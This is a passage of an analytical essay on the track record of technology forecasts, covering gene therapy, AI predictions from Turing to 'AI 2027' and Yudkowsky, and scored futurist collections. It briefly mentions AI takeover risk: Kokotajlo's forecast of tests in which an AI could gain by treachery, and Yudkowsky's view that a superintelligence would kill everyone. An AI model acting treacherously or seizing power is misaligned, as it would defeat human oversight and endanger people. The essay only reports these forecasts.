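Friedmann and Roblin described how a better treatment might work. New DNA would have to enter the cell, survive the enzymes that destroy foreign DNA, stay in the cell permanently and produce the right protein. Researchers could deliver a healthy gene by attaching it to the DNA of a virus that inserts itself into human chromosomes, after removing the virus's ability to cause cancer. Friedmann and Roblin thought that gene therapy "may ameliorate some human genetic diseases in the future". They gave no date, and opposed any more attempts on people for the foreseeable future.

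*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) asked a panel of experts when chemists could control hereditary defects through molecular engineering. Each expert named the year by which they thought this had an even chance of happening, read a summary of the other answers and then answered again. The median moved from 1993 to 2000, and half the answers in the later round fell between 1989 and 2015.

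That was a good forecast. In 1990 American doctors treated a four-year-old girl who had almost no working immune system. They took out some of her blood cells, added a gene and put the cells back. She did well, but she kept taking a drug that replaced the missing enzyme, so it is hard to say how much the gene contributed. In 2000 a team in Paris reported much clearer success with boys who had a related disease.

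The panel's forecast about genes is less impressive beside its other answers. Its median date for drugs that change the personality moved from 2050 to 2000 between rounds, probably because the organisers had reworded the question. If rewording can shift the panel's answer by fifty years, its success with genes may have been luck.

### A death, and several cases of leukaemia

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, had a mild form of the second liver disease, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors injected a modified cold virus carrying the missing gene into his liver, and he died four days later of a massive immune reaction. The FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and enthusiasm for the field collapsed.

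Of 20 boys treated in Paris and in a similar trial in London, five later developed leukaemia and one of them died. The virus had inserted itself next to genes that control cell growth. Friedmann and Roblin had asked in 1972 whether inserting DNA might disturb a cell's other controls. They had also worried that the immune system would attack the new enzyme, but they didn't foresee a fatal reaction to the virus.

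They were too pessimistic about whether doctors could safely remove cells, alter them in the laboratory and return them. They doubted it because cells tend to become cancerous when grown outside the body, but both the 1990 treatment and the Paris one used this method, as do several treatments now on sale.

Regulators slowed the field after 1999, but the underlying problem was that the viruses weren't safe enough. Friedmann and Roblin were right about the endpoint and about most of the obstacles, so their forecast doesn't help much in judging whether endpoints are easier to forecast than paths. They had also claimed very little, since they would be right if gene therapy ever helped with "some" diseases.

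### Approval without many patients

In 2012 European regulators approved Glybera, a gene therapy for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. It cost about €1 million, and only one paying patient had received it when its maker withdrew it in 2017. That same year the FDA approved a treatment for an inherited form of blindness. In 2023 it approved one for sickle cell disease that uses CRISPR gene editing, at a price of $2.2 million.

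The United States had 16 approved cell and gene therapies in January 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gene Therapy Drug Approval to Skyrocket by 2025, FDA Says* (2019). That month the heads of the FDA and of its biologics centre predicted 10 to 20 approvals a year by 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Develops Guidelines to Handle Expected Influx of Gene and Cell Therapy* quotes them as saying they based this forecast on the treatments then in development and the usual rate of success.

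The forecast was nearly right. Marden and Cho (2025), two lawyers who follow the field, count eight new cell and gene therapies in 2024. AABB's *CBER Director's Report Highlights Advances in Cellular and Gene Therapy, Transfusion Medicine* (2025), which summarises the FDA biologics centre's own report, gives ten approvals for rare diseases. For 2025, the FDA reports 58 new drugs and biological products, 46 of them from its drugs centre. That leaves at most 12 for the biologics centre, which also handles vaccines and blood products, so the number of new cell and gene therapies was at or below the bottom of the forecast range.

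The number of approved gene therapies is a poor measure of how many people benefit. BioPharm International's *Cell and Gene Therapies Gain Streamlined FDA Oversight* describes a forecast from a project at MIT of 40 to 60 important treatments by 2030, reaching about 50,000 patients. That is far fewer than the roughly four million American diabetics whom Friedmann and Roblin mentioned as possible candidates for large-scale treatment. Demand can also be weak among the patients who qualify. In 2025 Pfizer gave up its gene therapy for haemophilia B less than a year after its American approval, because few patients and doctors wanted it when existing drugs worked fairly well.

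The third liver patient was a baby, KJ Muldoon, who was born in Philadelphia in 2024 with a different enzyme missing. Doctors and scientists there designed a treatment for his mutation in about six months. It was a gene editor that changes one letter of DNA, carried to his liver by tiny droplets of fat instead of a virus. They gave him the first dose in February 2025. He was then able to eat more protein and take less medicine, though his doctors didn't call it a cure. Friedmann and Roblin had imagined adding a working gene, and didn't consider repairing the faulty one.

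Very few other people share KJ's mutation, so no company could recover the cost of an ordinary clinical trial. Regulation matters more here than it did for artificial wombs or risk tests. In November 2025 FDA officials proposed a way to approve custom treatments on evidence from a handful of patients. The regulatory-affairs society RAPS reports that the agency has also promised more flexible rules for manufacturing cell and gene therapies. The cost could fall a lot if each new patient needs only a small change to a treatment that regulators already know, but someone still has to make and pay for each version.

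## Artificial intelligence: forecasts of thinking machines from 1950 to 2026

The human brain shows that ordinary matter can think, much as birds showed that objects heavier than air can fly, though it doesn't prove that people can build a thinking machine. Several people who forecast such machines also wrote down how they expected people to build them, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare how well they predicted the endpoint and the path.

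### Turing's five-minute conversation

Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough to leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. (Guessing gives 50 percent.)

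No program managed this by 2000. In 2014 a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges in London, which is just inside Turing's limit, but there were few judges, and the boy's age and nationality excused many odd answers. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports much better evidence, from experiments with nearly 500 people. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers gave it a character to play, and 36 percent of the time when they didn't. Both results are within Turing's limit. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early.

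Some researchers think five minutes is too short. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. This doesn't affect Turing's forecast, which specified five minutes, but it does matter for whether machines can pass a harder test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen 2026) reports a test held in Finnish in May 2026, also with no time limit. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had seen far less Finnish than English. The model wrote its own instructions for playing a human. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Many of those who chose wrongly took slangy Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Even allowing for the small sample, the judges' true success rate was probably below 70 percent.

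Turing had been much more cautious about this harder version, saying in a 1952 BBC discussion that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. So he was too optimistic about the short game and, if the Finnish result holds up, too pessimistic about the long one.

Turing's estimates of what the machine would need were less accurate. Meta's Llama 3.1, which also passed the San Diego test when given a character to play, contains 405 billion learned numbers. At 16 binary digits each, that is about 6,500 times Turing's storage figure, though a smaller model might also pass. Turing also thought computers were probably already fast enough. Llama does roughly 800 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. A computer doing a million operations a second, far more than any could in 1950, would take about nine days to produce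 each one.

Turing did better on the method. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so by his reckoning sixty people could finish the job in fifty years:

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion digits.

Turing suggested that, instead of writing the whole program by hand, it would be quicker to write a simple program like a child's mind and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. He added that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Companies now train language models much as he described, and they understand little of how the resulting models work.

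If we ignore his dates, Turing was right about the endpoint and about learning, but wrong about storage and speed. This mildly supports the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast than paths.

### Chess, a theorem and some music by 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were already machines that think, learn and create. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. They also made four predictions for the next ten years, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

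| Predicted for 1967 | When it happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a strict one |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Perhaps the 1990s |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not yet |

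The generous reading of the second row counts the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996. Few people outside the subject had heard of it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, is much better known. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Strictly speaking, only the proof was new, since Riemann had proposed the theorem himself.

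Simon and Newell expected progress to come from *heuristics*, the rules of thumb people use when they lack a guaranteed method. They planned to work out how people solve problems and program computers to do the same. With J. C. Shaw, they had already written a program that found proofs in elementary logic this way. But Deep Blue won mainly by examining around 200 million positions a second on special chips, which no human player does. Claude is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that its makers tuned on examples. Its proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't look much like human mathematics either. When Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

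The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the predictions almost at once. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his view as being that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. He was right about the ten-year deadline, which the predictions missed. Simon still predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. That forecast had both an endpoint and a date, and in 1985 machines were still far from that ability.

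In 1998 a philosopher emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon replied in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998) that he considered all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. He didn't explain how he had scored them. By then he could count chess, the music and possibly the theorem as successes, but only by ignoring the deadline. Still, two have clearly come true by methods he and Newell didn't expect, so this case supports the claim about endpoints more clearly than Turing's does.

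### Moravec's cheap brain

In 1998 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast that cheap computers would match the power of the human brain in the 2020s. His estimate began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion before sending signals to the brain. From his work on robot vision, he judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the same job. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina's processing tissue, so he multiplied:

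10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Then he extended the trend in computer prices. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for $2,000 that does about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so he was right about speed. He also thought the machine would need 100 terabytes of memory, but the card has only about 1/3,000 of that.

The calculation leaves out the computation needed for learning. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Moravec's brain-equivalent computer would do about 10²³ in thirty years, or one two-hundredth as many. Companies used tens of thousands of expensive chips at once to build machines that could hold a conversation, and a cheap machine with the brain's speed would not have been enough.

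Moravec also expected robots to develop in roughly the order that animals had. They would have the abilities of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040, with abstract reasoning coming last. Instead, a computer has proved the Riemann hypothesis while robots still struggle to tidy a kitchen. This is odd, because Moravec was famous for pointing out that computers find intelligence tests easier than the skills of a one-year-old. His endpoint for 2040 is still open. On the path, he got the hardware trend right and the order of abilities wrong, which fits the record of trend forecasts for chips and solar panels. (Ray Kurzweil extended the same trends and published many more dated predictions.)

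### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story about the next five years of AI in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Starting from the present, he guessed the most plausible next year, then treated that guess as true when he predicted the year after. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the story with him and found it "frighteningly accurate", even though a forecast made this way should go wrong quickly because each guess depends on the earlier ones.

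He predicted that in 2023 companies would spend more than $100 million on training a model and earn enough to recover the cost, and they did. He expected the United States to restrict China's access to chips in 2024, but it did so in 2022. He predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer, in teams he called "bureaucracies" and people now call agents. He also described models writing "notes to self" before answering, a standard technique now called chain of thought. He expected AI assistants to arrive in earnest in 2026. He also predicted that safety researchers would stage situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and then argue about what the results meant.

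He made several kinds of mistakes. He expected the chip shortage to ease by 2024, but new factories were late and the shortage got worse. He thought developers would make agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots in 2026, and the number passed a billion.

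Kokotajlo's largest error was about politics. In his story, governments and parties flood the internet with AI propaganda, censorship grows, and by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he isn't sure how much covert propaganda there is. Collier observed that even people sceptical of AI had worried about misinformation.

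Kokotajlo made all these forecasts at the same time and for the same few years, which makes them unusually useful for comparing endpoints with paths. He was mostly right about the technical steps but mostly wrong about their effects on public life. If the divided internet he forecast for 2026 counts as an endpoint, his record is a counterexample to the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast. The leaders of the Human Genome Project similarly completed the sequence on time but misjudged what it would do for patients.

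The grading calls for some caution because Kokotajlo helped mark his own work. He also says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, and the essay is famous partly because so much of it came true. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, says the essay is easy to mistake for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years, but Alexander had by then written a sequel to it with Kokotajlo.

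### Grading "AI 2027"

The sequel is "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025. In their scenario, a fictional company fully automates programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. They gave numbers for many of the steps so that people could check the predictions.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, calculates a pace for each measurable prediction. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took about six months instead of the predicted two or three, so the pace was below 0.5.

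| Prediction in "AI 2027" | Result |
|---|---|
| Score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Zero to two months |
| China concentrates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

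They then averaged the results within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and combined the categories. This gave between 58 and 66 percent of the predicted pace, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as roughly 65 percent. Counting every prediction equally gives higher figures, a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They preferred the lower figure because they think computing power reveals less than the other categories about how fast AI is improving.

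At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. They expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates assume that a scenario running late in its first nine months will stay late by the same proportion, which is far from obvious.

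They thought most of the unquantified predictions were on schedule. Agents that could shop or fill in spreadsheets did appear in mid-2025 and struggle to find users, while programming agents caught on quickly. A few of these predictions were very safe. The scenario describes companies writing documents that set out how a model should behave, which the authors admit was already happening when they published.

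Outsiders using the same evidence have reached different verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the August 2025 predictions only weeks late. For the programming test, it used the 82 percent that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in late September by making many attempts at each problem. Commenters objected to counting that score, and one calculated that progress was a third slower than predicted even if it counted. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent tracker, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, and nine as too early to test. It also found that dangers were arriving sooner than capabilities. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before a model does so in the scenario.

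Statistics also give a reason to expect such a scenario to move faster than reality. The authors say it was quicker than their median forecast, though close to the single most likely year for several of them. A commenter explained that a chain of likely steps comes out too short because a step can take far longer than expected but can't take less than no time. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each will most likely take two months but takes three on average. The scenario will cover 20 months, but the real events will take about 30, so they will move at two-thirds of the predicted pace. People who understood every step correctly might therefore still make an error of that size.

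In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. The estimate changed partly because the project left out the 2025 predictions for benchmarks and computing power this time. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, automated programming would arrive 2.3 years after publication instead of 1.75, in mid-2027. The project called the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, "very on-point" and the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the predicted six, but the Chinese government had not carried out the predicted merger of its companies' projects.

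The forecasters' largest numerical error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. They suspected that the survey they had chosen was a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a copy of the August post on a discussion forum, replied that people who work on AI meet an unusual sample of the public. One of the forecasters agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the survey over his impression.

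The authors had published no newer grading by late November. Their personal forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moved later during 2025, to late 2029, then earlier, to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Nobody can score the scenario's endpoint until at least the end of 2027.

### "Situational Awareness" after two years

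Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, was strikingly plausible by 2027. His main evidence was that the computation used to train models was growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Better algorithms added a similar gain, so together they multiplied *effective compute* by about ten every year. Nathan Delisle checked these figures a year later and found them roughly right, though individual models deviated from the trend by up to a factor of three in either direction.

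A scorecard from the two-year mark, in mid-2026, sorted the essay's main predictions as follows:

- **On track:** models outperforming college graduates at much office work by 2025 or 2026, the growth of effective compute, and enormous investment in data centres, which ran ahead of his forecast.
- **Wrong:** freely downloadable models fading away while American companies keep a lasting lead through secret algorithms.
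- **Open:** AGI by 2027, and a US government project to build it by 2027 or 2028.
- **Too early:** an explosion in AI capabilities between 2027 and 2029, and superintelligence giving one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s.

The one clear failure affects his policy advice. He wanted American laboratories to guard their models like state secrets, but Chinese companies were giving away models only three to six months behind the best. Some readers thought it was too harsh to call him "wrong" on this point, because the best models remain private.

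Another scorecard, from March 2026, listed revenue as his clearest miss. He had expected a company to be earning $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. One reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two, with three months to go, isn't so bad. Claude did the analysis in the March scorecard, and the person who posted it supplied only the prompts and the framing. Claude also helped substantially with the mid-2026 scorecard, but the author of that one reviewed the sources and takes responsibility for the grades.

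Aschenbrenner's record so far looks like Kokotajlo's. Both were good at extending technical trends over a few years and worse at predicting what governments and rival companies would do about them.

### Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky claims to know the endpoint but not the path, so mistakes about the path don't directly contradict him. But he did once predict a path, and critics think people should trust his other conclusions less because that prediction failed. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made the best-known version of this argument in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

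Garfinkel looked back to about 1999, when Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, building machines from individual atoms, might well destroy humanity by around 2010. In 2001 the small institute that later became MIRI was planning to build a superhuman AI itself. Its best guess was that this would happen between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It planned to build a "seed AI", a program that would understand its own code and rewrite it to become more intelligent. The institute explicitly rejected the idea that general intelligence would appear if people simply added enough data and computing power.

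In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would overtake people. Yudkowsky thought one small team might find the key insights and build a program that could improve itself from below human level to far above it in weeks or less. Hanson expected many organisations to contribute and none to leap ahead. Critics also say Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks in that period. He argued that imitating one feature of the brain without understanding why the brain works gave no reason to expect intelligence.

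The most capable systems are now neural networks, not a seed AI written by a few programmers, and they improved over many years as large companies spent billions of dollars on data and chips.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about 20 when he wrote the earliest of these forecasts, and that he had disowned much of that work long before Garfinkel quoted it. They also objected that Garfinkel had collected failures without a matching list of successes, such as taking the dangers of AI seriously when almost nobody else did. (Yudkowsky later gave a higher probability than one of his main critics to an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened.) The first reply is reasonable for the nanotechnology forecast, but it doesn't apply to the debate with Hanson, when Yudkowsky was 29.

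In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, and within three days it was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky argued that this was more extreme than the position he had defended in his debate with Hanson, since a fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of human knowledge almost at once. Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task and that success at it is weak evidence about general intelligence. Hanson's own forecasts haven't been obviously more accurate, because he expected people to copy human brains into computers before anyone wrote an AI that could match them. The part of Yudkowsky's forecast about rapid self-improvement applies to AIs that can do AI research by themselves, so it is only now becoming testable.

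On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky was wrong about who would build advanced AI, how they would build it and when. His forecast of the endpoint, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, cannot yet be scored because nobody has built a superintelligence, and if it comes true, nobody will be left to score it. So he can't yet be counted with Turing, who was right about the endpoint and wrong about much of the path.

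## How typical the cases are: large sets of scored forecasts

Historians write about Cayley and Szilard because aircraft and the atomic bomb worked. If each fission had released only one neutron, hardly anyone would have read Szilard's patent. People mostly remember visionaries who got the endpoint right, so any mistakes in their forecasts are about the path.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people each forecast an endpoint and a path, and that endpoints come true 20 percent of the time and paths 50 percent, independently. Then 100 people have only the endpoint right, and 400 have only the path right. Now suppose historians write about half of the people whose endpoint came true and one in fifty of the others. They will write about 50 people who had only the endpoint right and 8 who had only the path right. Their readers will think endpoints are much easier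 to forecast, even though paths came true more than twice as often.

Scoring every forecast in a collection avoids this problem, provided the collection was chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities grade each forecast on a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning "not yet". About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

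About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. The judges gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Albright thinks forecasters did better in computers and communication because the equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

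Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations. He considered whether they meant something weaker, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

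Some of the misses may be due to vague wording. The judges largely agreed about satellite broadcasts, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". If four judges give such a forecast a 2 and four give it a 3, its average is 2.5 and it counts as wrong.

### Whether it happened and when

Albright's judges gave a single grade for whether an innovation had arrived and whether it had arrived in time. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored the two separately. They could check 310 technology forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if it missed the year of the event by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. For example, a forecast made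 in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while forecasts based on numerical data had the best timing. This looks like good support for the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast, at least for experts.

It did not hold up in a later study of longer-term forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30 percent rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser worked, paid for the study and chose the documents, which covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Mullins could check 435 forecasts but left 12 of them out of the main analysis because the predicted events happened more than 23 years late.

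| Result by 2018 | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Happened on time | 152 | 36% |
| Happened, but too early or too late | 84 | 20% |
| Had not happened | 187 | 44% |

Of the forecast events, 56 percent happened at some point, including the 36 percent that happened on time. Of the 271 forecasts that failed, 187 failed because the event had not happened at all, and only 84 because the date was wrong. Even without dates, 44 percent of the forecasts would not yet have come true.

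The expert forecasts did worst of any large group. Only 19 of 58 ever came true, against 52 of 78 forecasts based on numerical trends. But all except one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report, so this is mostly a result about one panel. The same panel dated gene therapy well, but only 11 of the 61 forecasts that Mullins checked from its report succeeded, which makes it more likely that the gene therapy date was luck.

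Random guessing would succeed 21 percent of the time. The expert forecasts succeeded 17 percent of the time, which is lower, but not by enough to rule out bad luck. Mullins concludes that every method did better than guessing, but the statistical test doesn't show this, because it could only have shown that a method did worse.

Both studies also found that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This is surprising, because Simon, Bhabha, Churchill and many others expected things too soon. However, Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, so the 187 that hadn't happened aren't counted as late, and neither are the 12 that came more than 23 years late.

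The two studies disagree about whether forecasts succeed less often at longer horizons. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 or 39 percent of forecasts in the 2013 study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and only 14 percent at longer ones. Mullins found no decline, with 34 percent succeeding at ten years and 37 percent beyond twenty. But the margin of error allowed for a success grows with the horizon, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one. Similar success rates therefore suggest that the errors, measured in years, grew too, as Barnett would expect.

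### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much better result. They took five works from 1991 to 2000 that described warfare in about 2020, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. They extracted 81 statements from these works, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average grade was 0.76.

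Like Albright, they found large differences between fields. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. (They removed the original writers' caveats first, so a statement that something was possible if research went well became a statement that it would exist.)

The scoring rule explains a good part of the high average. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into experimental use. Under this rule, Concorde would have been a complete success. Kott and Perconti ignored how many armies had bought a technology, because that depends on wars and politics, so they scored claims about feasibility but not about adoption or consequences.

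The average also leaves out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it didn't expect.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics often reply that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how well past thinkers in general had predicted the future, not just the ones famous for being right.

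Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* examines predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. It uses only their non-fiction. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of this work for predictions and scored those that looked at least thirty years ahead. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb usually assigned these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

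| Correct predictions | All | What technology can do | Technology's effects on the economy or culture | Difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky rates Asimov's forecasts as impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as bad. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their telephones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were trivial, such as that nobody would have invented time travel. He also contradicted himself about whether the common cold would be cured.

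All three writers predicted what technology would be able to do more accurately than how it would affect the economy or culture. Together, they were right about 51 percent of the time on technology alone and 35 percent on its effects. The history of flight shows the same pattern, but nobody chose this sample for its successes.

### Luu's futurists and Kurzweil's record

Dan Luu, a programmer, chose futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and judged them far more harshly. He scored Patrick Dixon at 10 percent, Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent. Most of the others had been too vague to score or had written mainly about dates still in the future.

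For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as good predictors, and he admits that this is a biased way to choose. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions about computing right. Luu thinks the better predictors knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything.

Kurzweil's central idea is that technology improves exponentially. In 2001 he wrote that people were adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and that within ten years they would be adding more than a year, enough to keep postponing death. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. He also expected computers to disappear as separate objects by 2010, with displays built into glasses. Even a forecaster who predicts a trend correctly can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon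 correctly predicted that telephone lines would get much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that households would have many of them.

Kurzweil's score depends enormously on who is counting:

- Kurzweil's own count gives 86 percent, from 115 predictions he considers correct and 12 "essentially correct", out of 147.
- Volunteers who checked his 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false.
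- A second check, of his 1999 predictions for 2019, found 52 percent simply false, and nearly three false or weakly false for each one true or weakly true.
- Luu's 7 percent comes from a list of predictions on Wikipedia.

Karnofsky relies on the two volunteer checks and calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that Karnofsky counts "weakly true" predictions as true, when they are false as written. Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, isn't due yet. It already seems correct for the five-minute version of the test, so he may prove right about the endpoint despite getting many milestones wrong.

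### How much depends on the scoring

These counts of Kurzweil's successes use different lists of predictions, so the gap between them can't come entirely from the scoring rule. Scoring the same forecasts under two different rules would measure the rule's effect better.

| Forecasts | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mullins, 423 forecasts | 36% happened on time | 56% happened at some time |
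| Kott and Perconti, 81 statements | 76% average credit | 89% were promising lines of research |
| Asimov, 66 predictions | 35% if ambiguous ones count as wrong | 44% if they are left out |
| Yegge, 9 predictions | 50% as written | 78 to 89% if roughly right is enough |

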